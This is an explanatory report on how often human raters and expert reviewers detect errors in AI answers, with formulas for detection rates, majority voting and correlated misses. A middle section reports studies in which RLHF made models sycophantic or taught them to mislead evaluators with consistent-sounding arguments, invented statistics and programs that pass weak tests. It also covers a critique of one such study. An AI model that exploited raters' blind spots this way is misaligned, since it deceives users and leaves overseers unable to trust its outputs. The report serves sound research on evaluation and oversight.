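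It isn't clear which mistake is more likely. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) concludes that faults people plant in software by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by a program resemble real ones. Text may be different. Readers of the stem cell paper found a far smaller share of its natural errors than journal reviewers found of planted ones, but that comparison is loose.

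The Air Force report suggests sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each category separately. Suppose ten of the planted errors contradict something else in the answer and raters find six, while the other ten are wrong facts and raters find two. If the 12 natural errors they report are evenly divided between the two kinds, the estimate is 6 / 0.6 = 10 contradictions and 6 / 0.2 = 30 wrong facts. The total is 40, compared with 30 when the two kinds are pooled, because raters miss more of the wrong facts. Each estimate is less precise because it uses fewer errors, so this method requires more planted errors.

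A variant of the test needs no planted errors. Two people check the same answers independently. To estimate the total number of errors, the tester multiplies the two people's error counts and divides by the number of errors they both found. If one finds 20, the other finds 25 and six are the same, the estimate is 20 × 25 / 6 ≈ 83 errors. The tester could use this method to estimate how many errors two specialists have both overlooked. The estimate is too low if both people tend to find the same easy errors, and too high if they search in different ways and so rarely find the same ones.

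### How a test can mislead

A detection rate can be wrong even when the sample is large. The table lists faults that a tester can look for.

| Fault | Effect on the result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The planted errors are too easy | d is too high | Raters catch nearly all of them but pass natural errors that specialists find |
| The edits leave visible traces | d is too high | People who don't know the subject and can't search still pick out the altered sentences |
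| Raters have no way to find the errors | d is low however careful the raters are | Specialists with the same tools and time miss them too |
| The "clean" text contains real errors | f is too high | Several raters object to the same statement in a clean copy |
| Scorers accept vague complaints | d is too high | Scorers credit reports on clean copies with finding the planted error |
| Raters recognize the test items | d is too high | They spend longer on test items than on similar ordinary ones |

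An AI model that rewrites the whole answer to insert an error may also change the wording elsewhere, leaving traces of the edit. Changing only the necessary words is safer. Omissions need particular care. If the tester removes the instruction to use a canner from the bean answer but leaves in "once the canner has cooled", raters may notice the gap only because of the leftover phrase.

Errors that the specialists overlooked in the clean copies can make the raters' false-alarm rate look higher than it is. Suppose 20 of 200 clean copies contain such an error, and raters mark 30 copies as wrong. If six of those 30 were marked for the overlooked errors, the true false-alarm rate is 24 out of 180, or 13%, rather than 15%. Overlooked errors can also inflate the detection rate if scorers look only at verdicts, because a rater may mark a faulty copy as wrong for an overlooked error without having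 seen the planted one.

Vague complaints can have a larger effect on the measured detection rate. Raters might find 30% of planted errors and mark 15% of correct answers as wrong. If they also object for unrelated reasons 15% of the time when they miss a planted error, they will mark 30% + (70% × 15%) ≈ 40% of the faulty copies as wrong. A scorer who counts any objection as a detection would report a rate of 40%, a third higher than the true one.

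## What a detection rate implies for labels from one rater or several

A planted-error test measures a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. People who use labels want to know how often a label is right, which depends on both rates and on the prevalence of errors. The examples here use a detection rate of 30%, close to the journal reviewers' figure for major errors, and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

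### Labels on single answers

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain an error. The rater catches 30% of the 200 and wrongly objects to 10% of the other 800.

| | Marked accurate | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Answers with an error | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 answers marked accurate, 720 really are, or 84%. With no rater at all, 80% of the answers would be accurate, so the rater's approval adds only four percentage points. Of the 140 answers marked wrong, only 60 contain an error, or 43%. In symbols, with p for the prevalence:

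P(accurate, if marked accurate) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)]

P(wrong, if marked wrong) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

This rater labels 780 answers correctly, while someone who approved every answer would label 800 correctly. The labels are still useful for deciding which answers to check. A specialist with time to check 140 answers would find 60 errors among the answers the rater marked wrong, but only about 28 in a random selection.

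A "wrong" mark multiplies the odds of an error by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 4 and d/f is 3, so the mark raises them to 3 to 4, a 43% probability of error. If the two rates are equal, the mark doesn't change the odds, which was roughly the case when Friedman and colleagues' professionals judged short answers.

How often an answer marked accurate is accurate depends more on how common errors are than on the rater. With the same rater, if 5% of all answers contain an error, 96% of those marked accurate are accurate. If 40% contain an error, that share falls to 66%.

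*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides real figures for these formulas. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers checked chatbots' answers to medical questions section by section. Medical experts then reviewed the sections where these annotators disagreed with one another or with an AI checker. Judged against the experts' verdicts, a single annotator caught 21% of the faulty sections, and annotators were right about 87% of the sections they marked as faulty.

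About 40% of the sections contained an error, partly because the researchers had a chatbot insert errors into some answers. These numbers imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%, so the annotators' objections were reliable. Their approval meant little, because a section that one annotator had passed was accurate about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a section nobody had read.

The 21% is uncertain. The experts counted some problems, such as bad citations, that the annotators' instructions had excluded, which makes the figure too low. But the count also omits errors that neither the annotators nor the AI checker noticed, which makes the figure too high.

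#### Working backwards to the prevalence

A developer who knows d and f can also estimate the prevalence from the share of answers that raters mark as wrong, m. Since m = pd + (1 − p)f,

p = (m − f) / (d − f)

If raters mark 14% of answers as wrong, the estimated share that are actually wrong is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 20%. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used the same relation to correct the verdicts of 14 AI models that judged feedback on students' programs. After calibration on feedback that people had checked, it estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points.

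When the detection rate d is as low as 30%, d − f is small, so small errors in either rate change the prevalence estimate a lot. A test with 200 planted errors only narrows d to between 24% and 37%, which puts the prevalence between 15% and 29%. The estimate is even more sensitive to the false-alarm rate f. If f were 13% instead of 10%, the estimated prevalence would drop from 20% to 6%.

### Labels on pairs of answers

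Now suppose a rater compares a correct answer with one that contains an error. If the rater notices the error, which happens with probability d, the correct answer wins. If not, the flawed answer wins with probability q, which depends on how attractive it is in other ways. Overall, the flawed answer wins this share of comparisons:

w = (1 − d)q

If the two answers are otherwise equally attractive, q is 0.5, and with d = 0.3 a rater prefers the flawed answer 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time. If the flawed answer is clearer or more confidently worded, q might be 0.8, and the rater prefers it 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time.

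A reward model turns these win rates into scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the flawed answer wins a fraction w of comparisons, its score minus the correct answer's is ln(w / (1 − w)). The difference is −0.62 for the answer with the plain error, which wins 35% of the time, and +0.24 for the one with the attractive error, which wins 56%. Training therefore penalizes the plain error and rewards the attractive one, although raters notice both equally often.

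Training favors the error whenever (1 − d)q is more than one half, which means whenever

d < 1 − 1/(2q)

| Chance that an unnoticed error wins (q) | Training favors the error if d is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% (never) |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

So if raters catch at least half of the errors, training doesn't favor an error, however attractive the answer is. If they catch 30%, whether training favors an error depends on how attractive the answer is.

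Wu and Aji's crowdworkers gave labels of the harmful kind. Their ratings imply that a full-length answer with several major errors would beat a correct answer half as long 58% of the time. The formula gives a similar figure, 0.81 × 0.67 = 54%, because 19% of crowdworkers noticed an error, by the earlier estimate, and the crowd preferred the longer of two correct answers 67% of the time. Among the degree-holders, the flawed answer would win only 31% of the time.

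The formula leaves out two things that make the flawed answer win more often. First, raters sometimes think they see an error in the correct answer. If they do so 10% of the time, and fall back on their general preference when they object to both answers or to neither, the flawed answer wins 40% of the time instead of 35%, or 60% instead of 56%. Second, raters may notice an error and choose the answer anyway, as the instructions for InstructGPT's training data would sometimes have required. If 20% of those who notice do this, the flawed answer wins 62% of the time instead of 56%.

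### What more labels can and can't fix

More labels make the observed win rate more precise, so they help only if the flawed answer's true win rate is below 50%. The table shows how often the flawed answer would get most of the votes if many raters from the same pool compared the same two answers.

| Number of labels | Flawed answer no more attractive (q = 0.5) | Flawed answer more attractive (q = 0.8) |
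|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 56% |
| 11 | 15% | 66% |
| 101 | about 0.1% | 89% |

When the answers are equally attractive, raters who miss the error split evenly between them, so the few who notice it decide the result. But if the flawed answer is more attractive, most of the raters who miss the error choose it, and they outnumber those who noticed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). When raters' choices lean towards agreement, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones, even if it learns from unlimited comparisons and can represent the raters' preferences exactly.

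The lean averages the log-odds of each win rate w, ln(w / (1 − w)), not the win rates themselves, so a few one-sided results can outweigh many narrow ones. Suppose flawed answers win 56% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is blatant. Their average win rate is 50.5%, but their average log-odds is (9 × 0.24 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.24, so flawed answers score lower on average. A good average can therefore occur even when, as in the other nine pairs, raters find the errors attractive and the flawed answers outscore their correct rivals.

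Training on the scores then enlarges the bias. In the idealized form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training changes the odds of giving one answer instead of another as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

Here β is how strongly the developer optimizes for the score. Suppose a chatbot gives the flawed answer 20% of the time and the correct one otherwise. With β = 5, a score difference of +0.24 raises the flawed answer's share to 45%, and a difference of −0.62 lowers it to about 1%. A slight majority among raters can therefore greatly change how often the chatbot gives the flawed answer.

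The tilt also appears in publicly released reward models. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer, then generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As the number of responses to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

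They suggest that raters may be choosing the answer that matches their own belief. A rater who shares the user's misconception would then miss the error and also prefer the answer that contains it, so q would be close to 1.

### Did training make models more convincing?

If training rewards errors that raters don't notice, the model's remaining errors should become harder to notice, so d should fall. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

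The question-answering model trained against two reward models, one learned from human evaluations of similar arguments and the other from general preferences that users expressed on a public chatbot comparison site. The programming model received a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people check programs.

People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the questions, evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows detection rates calculated from the published error figures.

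| Task | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training | Change in outputs people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 53% | 30% | +9.4 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 59% | 35% | +6.0 points |
| Programs | 70% | 52% | +14.3 points |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards, so they weren't putting in less effort. The model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves before training, but afterwards they were more consistent and sometimes included convincing invented statistics. Faulty programs also passed all the tests evaluators wrote more often after training.

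A fall of this size could turn helpful labels into harmful ones. If an answer with an unnoticed error wins 80% of the time, a drop in d from 53% to 30% raises the flawed answer's overall win rate from 37% to 56%. The next round of labels would then reward errors that the previous round had discouraged.

#### The challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws in the training setup. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The question-answering model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. Because it could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to sound convincing.

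They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they withheld the missing information again but kept their other changes, accuracy improved little, but the original problem did not return. The effect evidently depends on the details of training.

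According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often can't check everything either. But the published paper did not mention these limits and presented the setup as standard practice.

The challenge weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so the finding that evaluators caught fewer errors in the later outputs still stands. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its prompts were cut short too.

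The two papers fit the formula for pairs reasonably well. Without the story, a reward model has a detection rate near zero, so its scores depend almost entirely on how attractive an argument is. Giving it the story raises d and makes accuracy the easier way to earn a reward. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, and the resulting model misled people far less often when it was wrong. The danger therefore seems greatest where raters can't check an answer, and developers are also least likely to notice the problem there.

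*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and also made the model use more unverified claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language. This is consistent with the human result but doesn't replicate it, because the experiment didn't measure how often people recognized the language as misleading.

### Combining several raters

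Developers often have several people judge each answer and go with the majority. If raters miss errors independently, the chance that at least two out of three catch an error is

3d²(1 − d) + d³

With d = 0.3, a majority of three raters catches 22% of errors, fewer than the 30% that one rater catches. Flagging an answer when at least one of the three raters objects catches 1 − (1 − d)³ = 66% of errors, but raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 27%. The last two columns of the table assume a prevalence of 20%.

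| Rule for flagging an answer | Errors caught | False alarms | Unflagged answers that are accurate | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater objects | 30% | 10% | 84% | 43% |
| At least two of three object | 22% | 3% | 83% | 66% |
| Any of three objects | 66% | 27% | 89% | 38% |
| At least two of five object | 47% | 8% | 87% | 59% |

A majority vote makes objections more trustworthy and approvals slightly less so. Adding raters causes the vote to miss even more errors, since a majority of five catches 16% of them and a majority of nine catches only 10%.

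This is consistent with the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes as the reason people expect panels to work. According to the theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority vote more accurate. The effect reverses if each is right less than half the time. The rater in these examples is right about 78% of all answers but only 30% of the faulty ones, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong about a faulty answer.

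If the aim is to keep errors out of training data, a minority of raters should be able to block an answer. Flagging an answer when at least two of five raters object catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms than relying on a single rater, but costs five times as much. Flagging an answer when any of three raters objects is cheaper, but it flags 348 of every 1,000 answers, 217 of them wrongly. The three-rater rule makes sense only if someone can check the flagged answers or the developer can do without them.

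Jain, Ahmed and colleagues compared such rules on their 14 AI judges. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed feedback with known labels to find that four was the best threshold, and finding the best threshold for raters would require planted errors.

### Errors that everyone misses

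Independence is a generous assumption. Suppose half of all errors are invisible to everyone and each rater catches 60% of the rest. A single rater's detection rate is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of three raters catches an error is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47%

instead of 66%. No number of raters could get above 50%. Ten independent raters would catch 97% of errors if none were invisible.

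A majority of three does better in this case, catching 32% instead of 22%, because the raters are right more than half the time on the errors they can see. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues' majority vote may have benefited in the same way. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of the invalid feedback, more than most of these judges did, a majority would catch only about 4% of it. The majority actually caught 19.2%, which suggests that some errors were obvious to most of the judges and many others to hardly any.

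#### Measuring the overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same error. For two raters who each miss a share m of the errors, it becomes

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the two raters' misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each rater misses 70% of the errors (m = 0.7) and ρ is 0, both miss 49% and together they catch 51%. If half the errors are invisible to both raters, ρ is 0.43 and they catch only 42%. If ρ is 1, they catch 30%, the same as one rater alone.

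By the same formula, halving the correlation from 0.43 would raise the pair's combined detection rate from 42% to 46.5%. Raising each rater's own rate from 30% to 40% instead would raise it to 54%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing AI models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. By analogy, hiring raters with varied backgrounds may help less than hiring raters who catch more errors.

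AI judges overlap heavily. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

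Human raters may overlap less. In Cecil and Freedman's data, two annotators who read the same section both marked it as faulty about 2.4% of the time. The rate would have been about 1.8% for independent annotators with the same detection and false-alarm rates, and about 3.5% if half the errors had been invisible to all annotators. The observed rate corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, so a second annotator helped nearly as much as the independence formulas predict.

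That is encouraging, but the annotators had unusually mixed backgrounds, and the comparison covers only errors that a person or the AI checker eventually noticed. If everyone believes that green beans can be safely canned in boiling water, that error never enters the data.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreements

Planting errors is laborious, but statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy without knowing any right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method, for medical records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The method starts with a guess at the right answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with these guesses, then revises the guesses by giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

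Three raters provide just enough information to estimate the share of answers with errors and each rater's detection and false-alarm rates. These are seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations of marks on an answer give seven independent frequencies. Solving for the unknowns requires assuming that raters' mistakes are independent once the truth about each answer is fixed.

The two-person estimate of total errors makes the same assumption and can be too low when it fails. Suppose each rater flags 60 of 1,000 answers, all correctly, and both flag 36 of the same answers. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 errors, which implies a detection rate of 60%. But the same counts would arise if there were 200 errors and neither rater could detect half of them, in which case the true detection rate would be 30%.

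| | Estimate from disagreements | Truth if half the errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 answers | 100 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy of answers one rater passed | 96% | 85% |

Raters treat an answer with an error they can't see exactly as they treat a correct answer, so adding raters or answers can't reveal the mistake. The method counts the wrong answer as correct, which makes the raters look twice as good as they are.

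Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 patients, with four of the tests tending to miss the same infections. They analyzed the data as if all five tests were independent. The 95% intervals for how often the fifth test correctly cleared healthy people contained the true value in only about 8% of simulations.

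Models that allowed for the shared misses did much better, and Keddie and colleagues recommend using them even when any overlap is likely to be small. These models can handle infections that are hard for all the tests to detect, but they can't recover errors that no rater reports. Better weighting of the votes doesn't solve the problem either. On Kohli's panel, Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting scheme closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

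However, treating an imperfect checker as perfect is even worse. When Keddie and colleagues assumed that one flawed test was always right, their intervals for that test's accuracy never contained the true value. A developer who scores raters against a single specialist likewise assumes that the specialist is always right.

Planting errors avoids the problem because the tester can measure d and f directly. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that Dawid and Skene's model requires annotators to be independent, but a correction that uses known error rates doesn't. The correction does require the rates to apply to the answers being rated.

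Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that requires no known answers. Each judge sees a claim and its opposite separately, such as "boiling water alone makes canned green beans safe" and "boiling water alone does not make canned green beans safe." Anyone who accepts both is wrong about one of them, and if two people do so, they share an error. In tests on AI models' written verdicts, this revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. The check misses anyone who firmly believes the false claim, because they will reject the true one.

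### Does the journal figure apply to raters of AI answers?

The main argument for using the journal reviewers' 30% detection rate is that it comes from large experiments with similar results. Non-expert raters have also caught errors visible on the page at similar or somewhat higher rates.

The argument against applying one task's detection rate to the other is that the tasks differ in ways that could raise the rate (shorter texts, web searches) or lower it (less knowledge, more errors of fact), and these differences may not cancel out. Even if the two rates match, the match could be a coincidence that doesn't hold for the next model or group of raters.

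The journal figure is also a rate per error, whereas a rater usually gives one verdict on a whole answer. If an answer contains two errors and a rater has an independent 30% chance of noticing each, the rater has a 51% chance of noticing at least one. The journal figure therefore understates how often raters would reject answers with several errors. No false-alarm rate accompanies the journal figure, so the 10% used here is an assumption.

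Until a developer has tested its own raters, a reasonable guess is that they catch 30% of the errors a careful reader can find on the page and 20% of errors of fact. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught at most 21% of the errors in ordinary answers, and Cecil and Freedman's annotators caught 20% or 21%, depending on who judged the disputed sections. Many of those annotators had medical training, so raters without any could do worse. Zheng and colleagues found a rate of 5%, but their pilot was too small to establish how much worse.

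The table repeats the calculations for other detection rates, with a prevalence of 20%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and independent raters.

| d | Accurate, if marked accurate | Wrong, if marked wrong | Flawed answer wins (q = 0.5) | Flawed answer wins (q = 0.8) | Majority of three catches | Any of three catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 11% | 48% | 76% | 1% | 14% |
| 20% | 82% | 33% | 40% | 64% | 10% | 49% |
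| 30% | 84% | 43% | 35% | 56% | 22% | 66% |
| 40% | 86% | 50% | 30% | 48% | 35% | 78% |
| 50% | 88% | 56% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 92% | 64% | 15% | 24% | 78% | 97% |

The exact detection rate hardly matters for approvals of single answers. Raising it from 5% to 50% increases the accuracy of approved answers only from 79% to 88%, and a change in the prevalence of errors could easily have a larger effect. A developer who wants to know the accuracy of a set of approved answers should therefore put more effort into estimating the prevalence than the detection rate.

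Preference labels are more sensitive to the detection rate. With q = 0.8, the flawed answer wins most comparisons at a detection rate of 30% and loses most at 40%. The journal figure is too close to the threshold to predict whether training will favor or discourage the error. At 20%, training favors the error whenever q is above 0.625, and an answer doesn't have to be especially persuasive to reach that.

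## What expert raters add

Raters who know the subject can catch errors that others lack the knowledge to see, but they still overlook things, skip checks and keep doubts to themselves. In three recent experiments, people with relevant training caught an average of 12%, about 33% and 44% of errors. Those rates all fall within the range for non-expert raters, who caught between about 5% and 54%. However, the tasks and errors differed too much to show how much subject knowledge adds on its own.

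### Medical experts, students and AI researchers

Cecil and Freedman come closest to a direct comparison. Their annotators checked chatbots' medical answers section by section. The pooled detection rate was 21%, but rates differed greatly between the three groups.

| Group | People | Detection rate | Objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% | 90% |
| Students training for medical professions | 6 | 22% | 89% |
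| Medical experts | 8 | 12% | 80% |

These figures assume that the adjudicators, a separate set of medical experts, were right. Using professional fact-checkers' verdicts instead gives almost the same detection rates (35%, 23% and 11%).

The medical experts caught the fewest errors. One likely reason is that they could rely on what they already knew, whereas the AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for every answer. Some of the errors were bad citations, which are hard to notice without opening the source.

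The groups read different sections, which weren't assigned at random, so the AI researchers may have had easier ones. There were also only eight medical experts, so a few careless ones could have lowered their average. The result suggests that requiring raters to look things up can matter more than a medical degree, but it doesn't show that medical training makes people worse at this task.

Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset in which experts had marked the errors in chatbots' answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. An AI checker flagged 65 sections the experts had passed, and adjudicators agreed that 51 of them (78%) contained an error. Some of these errors were trivial or not really medical, and the original experts may have ignored them on purpose. Others could have caused harm, such as a false claim about how much bleeding is normal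 after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

#### How adjudication changed the labels

Based on the labels before adjudication, errors appeared rare. Two or more annotators had read each of 1,741 sections. They disagreed about 402 and unanimously passed all but six of the rest. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, most of them disputed, to medical experts and fact-checkers for adjudication. The medical experts found an error in 692, cleared 120 and split on 22. The fact-checkers found an error in 596, cleared 172 and split on 66.

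Unlike the medical experts who made the first pass, these adjudicators saw one short section at a time and knew that an earlier reviewer had objected to something. They saw an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the reviewers' comments and in 85% afterward. So, by their own final verdict, they recognized about three quarters of the errors without being told what was wrong. Medical experts who read whole answers caught 12%.

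Part of that gap comes from how the sections were selected, since an adjudicator who called every section faulty would usually have been right. The comments may also have led some adjudicators to report errors that weren't there. But the gap is large enough to suggest that experts are much better at judging a suspicious passage than at finding one.

Adjudicators are less dependable when they clear a section than when they find an error. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections independently and agreed on 81% of them. Both found an error in 90 sections, neither found one in only two, and they disagreed on the other 22. So when one expert cleared a section, the other had usually found an error in it. If a developer lets a single expert overrule objections, some of those decisions will probably be mistaken.

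### Physicians who approve AI drafts

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictional patients before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained an error. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, probably not because they lacked the knowledge to catch the errors.

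Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes that primary care physicians learn to recognize. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error. Only one physician corrected all four.

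The reply about the sick child is close to an omission error, because it gave generic advice about stomach viruses and left out the one thing the parent needed to know. Five of the 20 physicians caught it (25%, with an interval of 11% to 47%). They were qualified to notice what was missing, so raters without medical training would presumably do worse.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A developer therefore can't treat an expert's edits as evidence that the expert checked the facts.

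Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, the remaining errors could become harder for experts to catch as an AI system improves.

### Teachers who check an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. They recruited 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be mistaken, but not that any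 scores had been altered.

Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, so the 44% depends on how many large errors the researchers planted. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

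Participants seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% after seeing a planted score and 17% after seeing a correct one. These low rates aren't necessarily a failure, because participants had scored every video before seeing the AI's assessment and had no reason to change a score that was right. But a developer who looked only at revisions would have concluded that planted errors made almost no difference. The participants' disagreement was visible only because the form asked about it directly.

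The 44% is probably too high for errors of fact, because Dong and colleagues dropped any planted error that a viewer couldn't have recognized from the video alone. The videos also contained at least one unplanted mistake, in a biology video whose narration placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The participants were experts on teaching, but at least some were not experts in biology. A rater's qualifications have to match the claim being checked, and a single answer can contain claims from several fields.

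### Experience and resistance to wrong suggestions

Experience may help most when a text pushes the reader towards the wrong conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

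| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a developer who tested these radiologists only on correct suggestions would have seen almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those scans wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

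All the radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on the same scans without them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the readings had no consequences and that 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The effect of the high error rate is unclear, because frequent mistakes should have made the radiologists more suspicious, and rarer ones might fool them even more often.

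A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with the false markings. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

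A rater judging an AI's answer is in a similar position, because the answer is a suggestion the rater reads before forming an opinion. Trust in machines may not be the main problem, since physicians in an experiment Sánchez cites did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Which expertise counts

Developers usually have to choose expert raters by their qualifications. Journals have to choose reviewers the same way, and their records suggest that qualifications are a poor predictor of how well someone will review.

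The BMJ examined which reviewers write better reviews, using reviews collected for a trial of anonymous reviewing. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues reported early results in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, based on quality scores for 286 pairs of reviews. Reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average reviewer from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Quality fell by one standard deviation between the ages of 30 and 50. Academic position, a doctorate and the number of papers refereed each year made no detectable difference.

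Even the characteristics that mattered predicted review quality only weakly. In the published version of the analysis, youth and statistical training together explained only 2% of the variation in quality, according to Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*. In their own study of 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, they tried to use the reviewers' academic rank, training, grants and other experience to predict which reviews editors would rate as good. Given one good review and one poor one, the best prediction would have picked out the good one 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

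These results support only limited conclusions. The editors scored reviews for overall quality, which isn't the same as counting errors. The emergency medicine journal had also stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, which left less variation to predict. Everyone in these studies was a medical professional of some kind, so the studies compared experts only with each other, not with laypeople.

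Statistical training probably helped because so many faults in medical papers are faults of method, and a reviewer with that training can check the methods of a paper on any subject. Similarly general skills may explain why the degree-holders in Wu and Aji's experiment did so much better than the crowd on major errors without knowing the subjects. Careful reading and a willingness to look things up help with most answers, while specialist knowledge is needed mainly to catch omissions and false statements that look too ordinary to check.

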